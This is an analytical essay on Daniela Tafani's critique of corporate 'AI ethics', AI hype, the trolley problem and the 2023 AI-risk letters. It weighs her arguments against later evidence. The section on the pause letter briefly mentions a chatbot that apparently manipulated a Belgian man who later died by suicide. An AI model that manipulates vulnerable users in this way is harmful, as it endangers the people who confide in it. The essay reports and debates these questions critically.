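# Daniela Tafani on AI ethics, AI hype and the law

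## Who Daniela Tafani is and where the critique comes from

Daniela Tafani is an Italian political philosopher and Kant scholar who teaches the ethics and politics of artificial intelligence at the University of Pisa. Her main claim is that large technology companies pay for "AI ethics" to keep binding law away from their products. She also holds that much of what people say about AI, including the warnings that it could wipe out humanity, works as marketing. She makes her argument in a 2022 essay on AI ethics, a reply to the 2023 open letters on AI risk, and a case for banning systems that predict what individual people will do. All three draw on her older work on Kant and the philosophy of law.

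### Career

Tafani studied at the University of Florence and took the *perfezionamento*, the equivalent of a doctorate, in philosophy at the Scuola Normale Superiore in Pisa. She has also held a research fellowship at the University of Bologna. The University of Pisa's *Daniela Tafani* page lists her as a fixed-term researcher in political philosophy in the Department of Political Science. Bologna Business School, where she teaches on courses for managers and financiers, gave the same title on its own *Daniela Tafani* page in July 2026. In 2018 she obtained the national qualification for the more senior rank of associate professor, in both political and moral philosophy. She is also vice-president of the Italian Society of Kantian Studies.

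Her early books are about ethics and the philosophy of law, not computers. The Nexa Center for Internet & Society, a research centre in Turin where she is a fellow, lists *Virtù e felicità in Kant* (2006), on virtue and happiness, and a German-language volume on the philosophy of law in German idealism (2011). Tafani (2014), *Distinguere uno Stato da una banda di ladri* ("Telling a state from a band of robbers"), is about ethics and law in the twentieth century. Its title echoes Augustine, who asked what kingdoms without justice are except large-scale robbery. She also worked on libertarian paternalism, the policy of steering people's choices without forbidding any of them.

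Tafani has written mainly about AI since 2020, beginning with an essay on self-driving cars. In *Sulla moralità artificiale*, Tafani (2020) challenges machine ethics, the attempt to build systems that make moral judgements or act as moral agents. Writers in that field had used the trolley problem, which goes back to a 1967 article by the philosopher Philippa Foot, to ask whom a car should hit when a crash is unavoidable. In Foot's example, the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between a track with five workers on it and a track with one. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology turned such choices into an online game, the Moral Machine, and collected almost 40 million decisions from players in 233 countries and territories. Players clearly preferred to spare children over the old and, more weakly, businessmen over the homeless.

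Tafani replies that the law has no gap for a survey to fill. It does not rank human lives because states that protect the right to life and forbid discrimination have ruled out the question of whose life matters more. If every dilemma deserved an answer, she adds, we would also have to poll the world on whether the car should kill a Catholic or a Jew.

Much of Tafani's later critique is already there, but she only hints at the commercial motive that became her central accusation two years later. She describes a 1935 road-safety film, made for the Chevrolet division of General Motors, in which the narrator promises that a car would be the safest place in the world if only it could drive itself. She wonders, in a parenthesis, whether today's confidence in self-driving cars has similar commercial reasons.

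Her tone towards machine ethics hardened over the same period. In *L'imperativo categorico come algoritmo*, Tafani (2021) uses Kant to warn against thinking of machines as agents in the sense that people are. A moral agent can set its own goals, and can represent a rule to itself and then respect it or break it, whereas a machine follows rules that someone programmed or that it learned. She still expected research in machine ethics to make an important contribution to governing such systems. In the 2022 essay, however, she wrote that the money spent on AI ethics research pays for smokescreens.

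### Two premises from Kant

The later arguments use two ideas from this background. The first is that nobody may treat a person merely as a thing. Tafani (2022), in *What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives*, cites Kant's formula that we must treat humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Because of the word "merely", the formula allows some uses of other people. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means of getting to the station and does nothing wrong, since the driver has agreed to the trip and could have refused. Using someone becomes wrong when it disregards that person's own will.

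In *Do AI systems have politics?*, Tafani (2024) gives the example of milk in the fridge, which we can predict will go bad and deal with accordingly. She argues that claiming to predict a human being's behaviour with the same precision means treating that person as a thing. The distinction between persons and things is legal as well as moral, because persons have rights and exercise them over things. In the 2022 essay, she cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's constitutional court refused to let the state kill hostages aboard an aircraft to save a larger number of people, because doing so would degrade the passengers to mere things.

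Kant does not fully support the milk example, however. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he grants that, with complete insight into someone's mind, we could calculate that person's conduct as surely as an eclipse and still call the person free. So on Kant's own terms prediction cannot be the wrong. The wrong more plausibly lies in the decision that follows, when an official or employer acts on the forecast and nothing the person says or later chooses can count against it. Tafani's proposed ban concerns systems that combine prediction and decision, so her case survives this difficulty, but it has to rest more on the decision than on the prediction.

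The other premise is that law must secure people's rights, regardless of the goodwill of those who profit from violating them. Kant separates duties of justice, which others may compel us to perform, from duties of kindness, which they may not. Respecting someone's rights is a duty of justice, and Tafani recalls in the 2020 essay that Kant gave such duties priority. She takes an everyday example from Adam Smith, who observed that we do not rely on the benevolence of the butcher or the baker for our dinner. Tafani writes that technology companies that answer complaints with lists of principles are asking for a trust that nobody would extend to a butcher or a baker.

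This second premise applies even to well-intentioned companies. In a summary of the 2024 essay, Tafani compares certain rules on AI to asking whether a despot is benevolent or malevolent, when the subjects have lost their freedom either way. On this view, a company that kept every promise in its ethics charter would still hold a power over other people that only law can properly limit. One doesn't have to be a Kantian to agree, since the example comes from Smith and the idea that freedom means having no master belongs to a long republican tradition.

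### Where the work appears

Much of Tafani's writing on AI appeared in the *Bollettino telematico di filosofia politica*, a political philosophy journal that has been online since 2000. The University of Pisa publishes it, and according to the Diamond Discovery Hub's *Bollettino Telematico di Filosofia Politica* entry, it charges no fees and puts its articles under an open licence. Its founder, Maria Chiara Pievatolo, is professor of political philosophy in Tafani's department and has translated Kant's political writings. According to the University of Pisa's *Maria Chiara Pievatolo* page, she believes that small scholarly communities risk talking only to themselves when they give their copyright away to closed journals. She also holds that openness is the least that the "public use of reason" requires, using Kant's phrase for argument addressed to the whole reading public.

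The journal also practises open peer review. Usually, anonymous experts review a paper before publication, and an editor uses their reports to decide whether to publish it. At the *Bollettino telematico di filosofia politica*, the scientific committee first accepts a text, and readers then review it too. The journal's *Lista completa dei testi pubblicati* explains this by the principle that publication is only a beginning. The website splits each article into numbered blocks, and readers attach their comments to a block.

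Tafani offered the 2022 essay for open review on the Nexa Center's mailing list on 14 October 2022. One subscriber, who signed as rob, thanked her, praised the references and the pages on magical thinking, and promised to comment on the site if a thought worth sharing came up. The essay's page shows six comments, none of which concerns the two sections where Tafani explains how companies shape research and why AI ethics would need a kind of machine that does not exist. She is also one of the ten curators of the journal, the Bollettino telematico di filosofia politica, according to its *site map*. It seems fair to judge the essay by its arguments and its 139 references, and to give little weight to its having passed review.

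The 2024 essay went through a more conventional review, by anonymous reviewers at the journal *Etica & Politica*. Tafani thanks one of them for showing her that she had to spell out a crucial point, that treating people as things is built into predictive systems and no redesign can remove it.

The people around this work form a small, closely linked group. Tafani sits on the board of AISA, the Italian association for the promotion of open science, and Pievatolo has been its president since December 2023. Both belong to the Nexa Center, where Pievatolo is a trustee. The Polytechnic University of Turin founded the centre in 2006 to study digital technologies and their relation to society. Tafani gave a seminar there in May 2023. The centre's meetings regularly cover surveillance capitalism and free software, so her first readers probably shared many of her concerns.

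From 2023 on, she took the argument to audiences outside the university. Her slides from July of that year discuss cultural capture, which means winning over regulators and the public by shaping how they see a problem rather than by paying or pressuring them (Tafani (2023), *Etica dell'intelligenza artificiale e cattura culturale*). In September she presented slides to ACLI, a Catholic workers' association (Tafani, *Etica*), and in October she spoke to the regional government of Emilia-Romagna (Tafani, *Etica dell'intelligenza artificiale e politiche pubbliche*). She gave a talk for the Centro per la Riforma dello Stato, a left-wing think tank in Rome, in February 2024 (Tafani (2024), *Le proprietà politiche dei sistemi di intelligenza artificiale*), and spoke at SMS Rifredi, a mutual-aid society in Florence, in May 2025 (Tafani (2025), *L'insostenibilità dell'intelligenza artificiale*).

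Many slides recur across talks, but the Emilia-Romagna set includes a court case well suited to civil servants. An algorithm had handled the entire process of assigning teachers to Italian state schools. In 2021 the regional administrative court of Lazio held that the principles binding an administration still apply when it uses computers. If a decision comes without reasons, the teacher and later the judge cannot follow how the office reached it. The case illustrates the second premise, because the court needed only the existing law on administrative procedure and the constitutional right to defend oneself in court, not a new AI statute or a code of ethics.

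Roughly half of these works are in English: the 2022 and 2024 essays, a 2023 article on predictive systems in the *Journal of Law, Market & Innovation*, and a 2024 piece on European data protection law. The reply to the 2023 letters is in Italian, as are the 2020 and 2021 essays, the slides, and Tafani (2023), *L'«etica» come specchietto per le allodole* ("Ethics" as a decoy).

### Machine learning, AGI and ethics washing

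Three terms come up throughout her work. The first, machine learning, means building software by fitting a statistical model to data instead of writing out its rules. Suppose a bank wants a program to assess loan applications. Programmers could write the rules, such as a minimum income and a maximum debt. With machine learning, the bank supplies records of past borrowers, and the system repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the known results as closely as possible.

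Tafani says that a program that follows written rules can show which rule led to an answer, while a machine-learning system cannot at present explain its results. It will also pick up any regularity in the data, relevant or not. One of her examples is a borrower who pays a very high interest rate because he buys the same brand of beer as people who failed to repay. But she credits machine learning with rapid and genuine progress in generating text, recognising faces, searching images and identifying music.

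Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system able to do most of the intellectual tasks that people can do. In her slides, Tafani takes her definition from *Rebooting AI* (2019), a book by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, and contrasts AGI with narrow AI, which performs one task or a few. She adds that every system now in use is narrow. Tafani was still showing the same definition in May 2025, but it is now dated. A single language model can translate, write software and work through mathematics, which is hard to describe as a few specific tasks.

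Tafani also has a more demanding test for AGI. In the 2024 essay, she writes that a system with AGI would reason logically, genuinely understand language, distinguish causes from correlations, and have common sense. It would also act on its own representation of a law, which is Kant's mark of a rational will. A machine might pass the first test, which is based on how many tasks it can do, and fail the second, which concerns the understanding and reasoning behind its performance. Her claim that no present system can make a moral judgement rests on the second test, so the growing range of tasks that models can do weakens the claim but doesn't settle whether it is true.

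Ethics washing, a term modelled on "greenwashing", is the use of ethical principles, boards or research to look responsible and so avoid binding law. Tafani cites Ben Wagner's 2018 chapter "Ethics as an Escape from Regulation" for the idea, and uses the term to mean that companies offer ethics as a way out of legal rules while carrying on business as before. She is not criticising moral philosophy in general. She belongs to the Italian society for the ethics of AI, and in the abstract for the Nexa Center for Internet & Society's *106° Nexa Lunch Seminar* (2023) she notes that critics had exposed corporate ethics so effectively that many people now dismissed all moral philosophy as useless or harmful.

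Tafani uses "AI ethics" broadly, though, to cover engineering research as well as corporate codes of conduct. In her 2023 slides, she treats "value alignment", the effort to make an AI system's behaviour fit human values or intentions, as a newer name for AI ethics. By February 2024 she had added "constitutional AI", a method of training a model against a written set of principles.

Tafani explains the charge to general audiences with the example of a washing machine that floods the house at every wash. The repair technician insists that the machine works very well and that all that remains is to find out how to program it for fairness. The comparison contains two claims that need separate evidence: that the machine is broken, and that the technician brings up fairness to avoid repairing it.

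## The 2022 essay on AI ethics as a way to avoid regulation

Tafani published *What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives* on 7 October 2022, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it she defends both claims behind the washing-machine comparison, that the product doesn't work and that talk of fairness serves to hide this. If both are true, the law should keep such systems out of decisions about people's lives.

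### Three features of magical thinking

Tafani starts with three features of magical thinking that she finds in the way people talk about AI. The first is treating objects as if they had minds. Her main example is ELIZA, an early chatbot by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. One version imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. We assume that whoever gives a fitting answer has understood the question, which is generally true of people, and we assume the same of machines. More cautious observers suppose that understanding will be the next step. Tafani answers them with a joke from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart that, by this reasoning, the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

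The second feature is the conjuror's trick of showing an effect while hiding what it takes to produce it. Companies describe algorithms that "learn" by themselves in a weightless "cloud", and leave out the mines, the power-hungry data centres and the people who label data for piece rates. Amazon named its platform for such piecework Mechanical Turk, after an eighteenth-century chess machine that had a person hidden inside. The third feature is the belief that one can foretell what each individual will do. Tafani compares this belief to astrology, and she later proposed a ban on such predictions.

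Tafani thinks that inflated claims about AI stop convincing people once we call things by their proper names. The Italian technologist Stefano Quintarelli suggested replacing "artificial intelligence" with SALAMI, for "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences", because nobody would ask whether a salami has emotions. Renaming is a good defence against such claims, but it neither shows nor changes what a system can do, such as translate Japanese.

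### Who pays for AI ethics

According to Tafani, large technology companies provide almost all the funding and promotion for AI ethics, although the field arose in response to harm done by their own products. She compares this to Big Tobacco, which paid for academic research that suited its business. Funders can influence the results, theoretical framing and even tone of research, and she cites a 2020 Reuters report that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". This is cultural capture, because a regulator who already thinks of discrimination as a technical defect will leave it to technicians.

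Parviainen's *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics* reports that Oxford University received at least £17 million from Google in the 2010s and that Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million in 2019 for a centre on AI ethics. In 2023, a company could pay $75,000 to have its logo displayed and receive a spoken acknowledgement at the field's main conference, on fairness, accountability and transparency. These sums are substantial, but "almost entirely" still looks too strong. Most of the Oxford money went to technical research, and when Amazon offered up to $10 million for work on fairness, the US National Science Foundation committed the same amount.

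In *L'«etica» come specchietto per le allodole*, the 2023 essay on ethics as a decoy, Tafani describes a market for research on AI ethics. Governments cut university budgets and reward researchers who bring in industry money, while companies want ethics research with predictable conclusions. Universities supply it, and Tafani compares their autonomy to that of a megaphone. The research works as advertising for the company, but nobody recognises it as such because it comes from someone else. It also can't interfere with the company's business, or it would lose its value to the company.

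The source of funding does not by itself show that the research is wrong. A method for measuring bias can be sound whoever paid for it, and it took medical evidence to show that the tobacco industry's claims were false. Funding gives readers a reason to check a claim. It can also affect which questions researchers ask, and Tafani's argument is stronger on this point. She observes that they propose better data or better algorithms and rarely consider leaving a system unbuilt, a gap that even many sound papers on repairing a hiring algorithm would not fill.

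It is hard to say what would count against this version of the claim. Six of the 139 references in the 2022 essay are papers from the same sponsored conference, and one of them is about corporate capture at the conference itself, so company money evidently didn't keep these critics off the programme. In the decoy essay, Tafani explains that companies absorb criticism, co-opt the weaker critics and punish dissent. Her example of punishment is Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethics team and had refused to take their names off a paper about the harms of large language models. (Google maintained that Gebru had resigned.) The case is serious, but no finding could refute the claim if silence and publication both confirm capture.

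On 23 October 2022 Giuseppe Attardi, a computer scientist at Pisa, agreed on the Nexa Center's mailing list that algorithmic decisions are a political matter, but questioned whether companies had set the agenda. He thought the ethical framing suited the companies but came mainly from the experts whom the European Commission had picked as advisers. He added that Europe should have spent money on mastering the technology instead of on regulators.

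Tafani conceded the first point in her reply the same day, but argued that industry had captured the experts too. She cited the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had sat on the Commission's expert group and was tasked with drafting "Red Lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, such as autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. Metzinger recalled that the chairman, a former Nokia executive, gently asked whether the word "non-negotiable" could be removed. Industry representatives then insisted on dropping "Red Lines" altogether, and the published guidelines used the phrase "critical concerns". Attardi wrote back that another member had criticised Metzinger for signing the document without objecting.

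This is one participant's account, but it is specific and is better evidence of capture than any funding total. Tafani told Attardi that ethics was working extremely well as an escape from regulation, yet the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and banned some forms of social scoring. In Europe the guidelines at most delayed and softened binding law. This is consistent with the decoy essay, where she says that companies want to avert regulation "or at least postpone" it. She did not respond to Attardi's complaint about what regulation costs Europe.

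### What a moral machine would need

The philosophical core of the 2022 essay is a list of conditions that AI ethics would have to meet if anyone took it seriously. Tafani first asks for a moral theory that resolves every conflict, leaving no genuine dilemmas, and that is shared widely enough for the public to accept its use in machines. Someone would then have to show that this theory, or a coherent part of it, can be turned into computation. Finally, the machine would need AGI in her demanding sense. She holds that nobody has met any of these conditions, and adds in a footnote that they apply equally to talk of "algorithmic fairness" or "value alignment".

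She therefore calls such work "cargo cult ethics", after a 1974 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman. In Feynman's story, islanders who had seen aircraft bring goods during the war built runways, lit fires along them and sat a man in a hut with wooden headphones. Everything looked right, but no planes landed. Tafani thinks that fairness and alignment research copies the outward form of moral judgement without the understanding that makes it work.

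The first condition seems too demanding. Judges and doctors make moral decisions without a theory that eliminates dilemmas, and it isn't obvious why a machine should need one.

The footnote is the weaker point, because Tafani asserts it without an argument and much fairness work doesn't require the machine to judge anything. Suppose a bank's staff decide that their loan system should not turn down reliable women more often than reliable men. They measure both error rates, then change the system or scrap it. The staff make the moral judgement, so the software doesn't have to. One of Tafani's own examples suggests the same. She says that an automatic soap dispenser that fails to respond to Black people's hands is simply a broken machine and should be taken off the market, and she grants that a machine doesn't always need AGI to work properly. But a manufacturer who tests dispensers on hands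 of every colour is doing fairness work.

She also cites the 2022 *AI Index*, a survey reporting that research on AI ethics had "exploded" since 2014 while bias grew with model size. The simultaneous rise in research and bias is poor evidence that the research was useless, for the same reason that she distrusts correlations in machine learning.

Part of her argument is right. Somebody has to choose the standard of fairness, different standards can conflict, and engineers who choose one on their own settle a political question without a vote. Her conditions also apply better to the more ambitious kinds of alignment. A developer who trains a chatbot to refuse recipes for poison has already made the judgement, but a system meant to act well in situations nobody foresaw needs something that at least functions like moral judgement.

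### The trolley problem and the dishwasher

Tafani argued in 2020 that the law already forbids choosing crash victims by age or status. In the 2022 essay, she adds that manufacturers benefit when the public debates whom a car should spare, because the debate presents the car as a moral agent and distracts from whether it can stop in time. She imagines an "ethics of dishwashers" that would teach a dishwasher to decide fairly whose house to flood; in her talks, the example is a washing machine. On the mailing list in November 2022, she described building a house between a nursery and a supermarket, and said she would find another engineer if hers asked which of the two the house should fall on when it collapsed.

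Tafani relies on the German constitutional court's 2006 ruling on hostages aboard an aircraft. A 2021 German law on autonomous driving takes much the same position on cars, forbidding software to weigh human lives by personal characteristics. This supports her view that the legal system has an answer, although parliament evidently saw a need to put it into legislation. The law leaves open the smaller question of how a car should distribute risk between people. For example, a car that passes between a cyclist and a lorry has to leave more room on one side than on the other, and better brakes won't remove that choice.

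Not all philosophical work on self-driving cars serves as a diversion. In *Autonomia, automazione, mediazione*, Fossa criticises the hype about them and argues that protecting human autonomy requires an ethics of transport as a whole, not just vehicle design.

The factual claims in the example have aged badly. Tafani wrote that, in recent tests, self-driving cars had hit every oncoming vehicle that entered their lane and a third of the cyclists who crossed it. The tests came from the American Automobile Association's report *Evaluation of Active Driving Assistance Systems*. Such systems assist a human driver who remains in charge, so the results were weak evidence about cars built to drive themselves. Her pessimism was common at the time. Etherington (2022) told readers of the news site TechCrunch, in *It's time to admit self-driving cars aren't going to happen*, not to expect such cars at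 scale in their lifetimes. On the mailing list, the computer scientist Enrico Nardelli expected them to spread only in closed settings such as quarries, and Tafani predicted that they would appear only on dedicated roads.

Driverless taxis now carry passengers on ordinary streets in several American cities. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, the taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, published a study of 56.7 million driverless miles. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, the taxis had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. Tafani's caution about funding applies, since the company was assessing its own product. But Waymo must report crashes to the federal safety regulator, which publishes them, so outsiders can check the count. The taxis still make serious mistakes,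 and in December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because they had driven past stopped school buses. They also depend on remote staff who advise a car when it gets stuck, which fits Tafani's point about hidden labour.

These results undermine one premise of the essay. Tafani listed driving on common urban streets among the tasks that require AGI, and concluded that machine learning "simply" does not work for it. It is much more plausible that the task never required AGI than that the taxis have it. The fact that people use common sense for a task therefore doesn't show that a machine without common sense will fail at it, and that claim needs separate evidence for each use.

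The results also support an objection that Davide Lamanna had raised on the list. Road traffic kills about 1.35 million people a year, he wrote, and if automated cars killed fewer, he would accept the risk of dying by an "inorganic hand". Tafani replied with the example of the house and the nursery, which answers the trolley problem but not Lamanna's point. Still, she wanted people to ask about safety, and the taxis' improvement on human drivers in ordinary crashes could be measured without ranking victims.

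In the decoy essay, Tafani thinks that two ideas about responsibility help manufacturers to escape liability. Some philosophers hold that nobody may be answerable for what a learning system does, and some policymakers want a human supervisor who can step in. In her view, a supervisor who must correct an inscrutable system within an instant can only serve as a scapegoat. Her evidence is an American investigation which found that Tesla's Autopilot had switched itself off less than a second before some crashes. She suspects that Tesla designed it this way to shift the blame. The timing alone doesn't prove this, since a system designed to switch off when it can no longer control the car would show the same pattern. But her point about the supervisor doesn't depend on Tesla's motives, because nobody can take over a car in under a second.

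### Delphi and machine judgement

The essay's other example is Delphi, a research prototype from the Allen Institute for AI that learned from a large catalogue of people's moral judgements. When asked about genocide, it answered that people should commit it if it made them happy. It also said that eating children was "okay" for someone who was really hungry. Tafani concludes that no AI system of the day could make even the most trivial moral choices, such as rejecting what everybody finds repugnant. She also draws the stronger conclusion that no machine-learning system will ever make moral judgements, because judging an action requires understanding it.

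The weaker conclusion no longer describes what systems produce. Current chatbots routinely reject genocide. In a study by Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025), Americans rated moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than that of the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". However, ratings measure how advice strikes readers, and fluent prose may be enough to impress them. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that several models leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question without changing the situation.

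The second study gives Tafani some support, because a judge whose verdict depends on the phrasing understands the case poorly. But people have a similar fault, and both teams tested models that have since been replaced by newer ones. If understanding is something beyond any performance we could test, no experiment can refute or confirm her stronger conclusion. For someone deciding whether to let a system give advice, its error rate seems more useful to know than whether it understands.

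### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

Tafani ends the essay by listing the political measures that a genuine ethics of AI would include: paying the workers who label data, counting environmental costs, limiting the collection of personal data, confronting monopolies, and refusing to use opaque statistics to make decisions about people's lives. She wants the law to secure these things and thinks that getting such laws will probably require social conflict. She argues that companies prefer the word "ethics" because it lets them treat a dispute about power as a subject for specialists.

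This criticism risks discrediting moral philosophy along with corporate ethics, as the legal scholar Bietti warned in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). Bietti agrees that companies use ethics to head off regulation, but objects when critics reduce ethics to a communications strategy or treat philosophy as a rival to political action. She argues that philosophy is a way of inquiring that helps people evaluate competing policies, including the choice between self-regulation and law. Tafani takes up Bietti's phrase "ethics bashing" in the decoy essay. Tafani's own position requires separating moral philosophy from corporate ethics, because "nobody may treat a person merely as a thing" is a moral claim before it is a legal one. Green (2021), whom she cites in 2022, similarly sees the dispute as one over what "ethics" means and who gets to define it.

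Edward Harcourt, a philosopher and interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, makes a more recent criticism in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026). He condemns ethics washing, but also coins the term "us-washing" for blaming AI, or the greedy firms that make it, so that the rest of us look innocent. He once saw a note on the back of a station till that told staff to smile when they gave change, and concludes that people were treating one another as instruments long before chatbots. This is a fair corrective to accounts that blame monopolies for all the harm, but it applies better to people who choose to chat with a machine than to Tafani's main cases. A loan applicant rejected by an algorithm did not choose it and may not know it exists.

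Intent is the hardest part of her charge to prove. On the mailing list, Tafani insisted that companies build and spread the story about AI ethics deliberately, for gain. *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) avoids the problem by defining ethics washing as advertising a commitment to ethics without acting on it, whatever the organisation's managers intended. The paper's example is the outside council that Google announced in March 2019 and dissolved nine days later. Its members were to be unpaid, meet four times a year and give advice that Google's engineers could ignore.

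Biddle and colleagues propose testing whether an ethics office is more than a symbol by looking at its power. An office has power if it helps the company cope with uncertainty, if others can't easily replace it, and if the company's main work would soon falter without it. An investigator can ask whether the office is allowed to refuse a project, whether it has ever done so, and whether other departments obey. Passing the test doesn't prove that a company acts ethically, because a powerful office may still be too small, waive its rules before a deadline, or help cover up misconduct.

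This gives critics something to check, which Tafani's essay does not, and it could clear some of the companies she accuses. She would probably reply that even a serious ethics office leaves people's rights up to private companies. But Biddle and colleagues count government regulation among the few pressures that can give such an office power, since a company that faces fines needs someone who can stop a project. If they are right, binding law would make corporate ethics more serious, and a company that lobbies against the law weakens its own ethics staff.

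## The 2023 AI risk letters, hype and existing law

Two American non-profits issued public warnings about AI in the spring of 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It complained of an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their makers could understand. According to Popular Science, the institute wanted independent experts to use the pause to develop rigorously audited safety protocols. The letter also called for public funding for safety research and for legal liability for harm caused by AI. The first signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk. Akhil's *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (2023), published in the institute's newsletter, compared the letter to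 the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, in which scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb urged the American government in 1945 not to use it on Japan without warning.

The Center for AI Safety published the other warning on 30 May, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. None of them had signed the pause letter, which, unlike this statement, contained a specific request to them.

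### Out of control, or outside the law?

Tafani replied in the essay *Sistemi fuori controllo o prodotti fuorilegge?* ("Systems out of control or unlawful products?"), whose subtitle refers to "so-called" artificial intelligence and the reawakening of the law. It came out in May 2023, so it belongs more to the debate about the pause letter than to the one about extinction. On the Nexa Center's mailing list that April, she had explained the same contrast with two cartoons. Talk of superhuman minds makes people think of Mickey Mouse as the sorcerer's apprentice, who has called up a force he can't control. She thought the Big Bad Wolf, who lures the little pigs to eat them, was closer to the truth.

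Her first reaction, in the thread *[Un'alternativa a] Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), had been angrier. She called the letter an insulting move. It warned of phantom future risks, she wrote, as if no harm had already been done by exploiting people, data and natural resources, or by releasing deliberately deceptive tools. She recalled the scene in *Huckleberry Finn* where Huck says that a steamboat explosion hurt nobody but killed a Black man, and Aunt Sally answers that this was lucky, because sometimes people do get hurt.

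On the same day, four critics of large language models made the point more soberly in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* (Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that the harms already exist and result from what people and companies do with automated systems. They wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.

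The complaint about neglect is only partly fair, since the pause letter did ask for liability. Tafani does not object to stopping AI products as such. She recommended a rival open letter from the University of Leuven, written after the suicide of a Belgian man who had been confiding in a chatbot. It called on regulators to use data protection and consumer law and, if necessary, targeted moratoria. She disagrees with the pause letter about what to stop and on what grounds. The Leuven letter would stop a product because it manipulates its users, while the Future of Life Institute would stop research because of what it might lead to.

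Two members of the mailing list disagreed with her. Giuseppe Attardi, who signs as Beppe, also opposed the pause, but his reason was that he wanted publicly funded researchers to catch up with the companies. He thought a six-month pause would be a token measure. Andrea Bolioli conceded that hype was a problem but pointed out that the systems were real, not just stories told by the companies selling them. He compared the situation to a world where cars have just been invented, anyone may drive without a licence, nobody knows why the engines work, and manufacturers keep selling faster ones. The comparison is good because Bolioli treats AI as a product, as Tafani does, and is still alarmed by the speed of development.

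### How hype works

Tafani describes "artificial intelligence" as both the name of a technology and a speech act, an utterance that does something, as saying "I promise" does. She takes the idea from a 2021 article by Peter Lewis, Stephen Marsh and Jeremy Pitt. One example on her slides is a call centre whose home-working staff are told that "an AI system" is watching them. The announcement can keep people at their desks even if the software is crude. If the software then reports the wrong person, the manager can blame the system. She concludes that the phrase both lets managers dodge responsibility and gives them power over the staff.

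In the 2023 decoy essay, Tafani uses "hype" to mean exaggerating what AI systems can do, usually to sell them. The exaggeration tends to start from a real success. Her examples are claiming that a program understands a sentence because it can translate it, or that it can recognise a thief because it can recognise a face.

She lists three fallacies that sustain such claims. The first is the functionality fallacy, in which people assume without evidence that a system can do its task. For example, a school may spend months debating whether cheating-detection software is fair to all its pupils before anyone has checked whether it works. The second is arguing from the future or from science fiction, in which people credit a product with what a later one might do. Tafani's slides from July 2023 list only these two. By September she had added the fallacy of the first step, in which people take an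 early success as the start of a continuous path to human-like intelligence. The Dreyfus brothers aimed their joke about the monkey at this fallacy.

The exaggeration persists partly because investors can profit from it. Tafani argues in *Le Big Tech e il racconto dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2024) that venture capitalists don't need a technology to work, only for people to believe in it long enough to give them a return, provided that somebody else pays for the damage. In a slide in *Transizione digitale* (2025), she compares AI to Tinker Bell, the fairy in *Peter Pan* who fades when the audience stops believing in her and applauding.

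The label "AI snake oil" comes from the same line of thought. Clark Stanley, a self-styled cowboy, sold Americans a liniment as a cure for everything. Tafani lists its ingredients as turpentine, mineral oil, cooking fat, chilli, paint thinner and insecticide, and adds that Stanley warned customers against imitations. Quintarelli's joke name for AI, SALAMI, is meant as a remedy, and people on the mailing list used it in earnest. One of them wrote in April 2023 that existing law already applies to SALAMI.

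Tafani lists three kinds of AI product that are sold for things they cannot do: self-driving cars, systems that predict individual behaviour, and text generators such as ChatGPT. She describes text generators as autocomplete that writes "I" and "I'm sorry", and says they produce plausible text with no informational value. Her slides illustrate this with a supermarket's recipe bot that suggested a mixture giving off chlorine gas, and a Microsoft travel article that recommended a food bank as a tourist attraction. Her better evidence is the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI admits that the model invents facts and does so more convincingly than earlier versions. She asks why anyone should call these future risks when OpenAI has listed them as properties of a product already on sale.

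The pause letter relied on claims of this kind. Tafani recommended a paragraph-by-paragraph critique by the linguist Emily Bender, which Biscuolo quoted approvingly on the list. The letter described AI as becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", and Bender pointed out that the footnote for this claim cited OpenAI's own publicity and a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. This was a fair criticism in 2023, because people who wanted to slow the AI companies down had repeated the companies' account of their products.

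### What the systems could do by 2026

In her May 2025 slides, Tafani says that all present AI is narrow and adds, citing Marcus and Davis, that these systems work only if what they encounter is not too different from what they have encountered before.

An unsolved mathematical problem is a good test of that condition because its solution cannot be in the training data. In September 2026, Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that a smooth outside force can make the equations produce infinite speeds. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, the case also fits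 Tafani's complaint that companies hide the human labour behind a result. But a text generator that proves a theorem has produced information, regardless of who deserves the credit.

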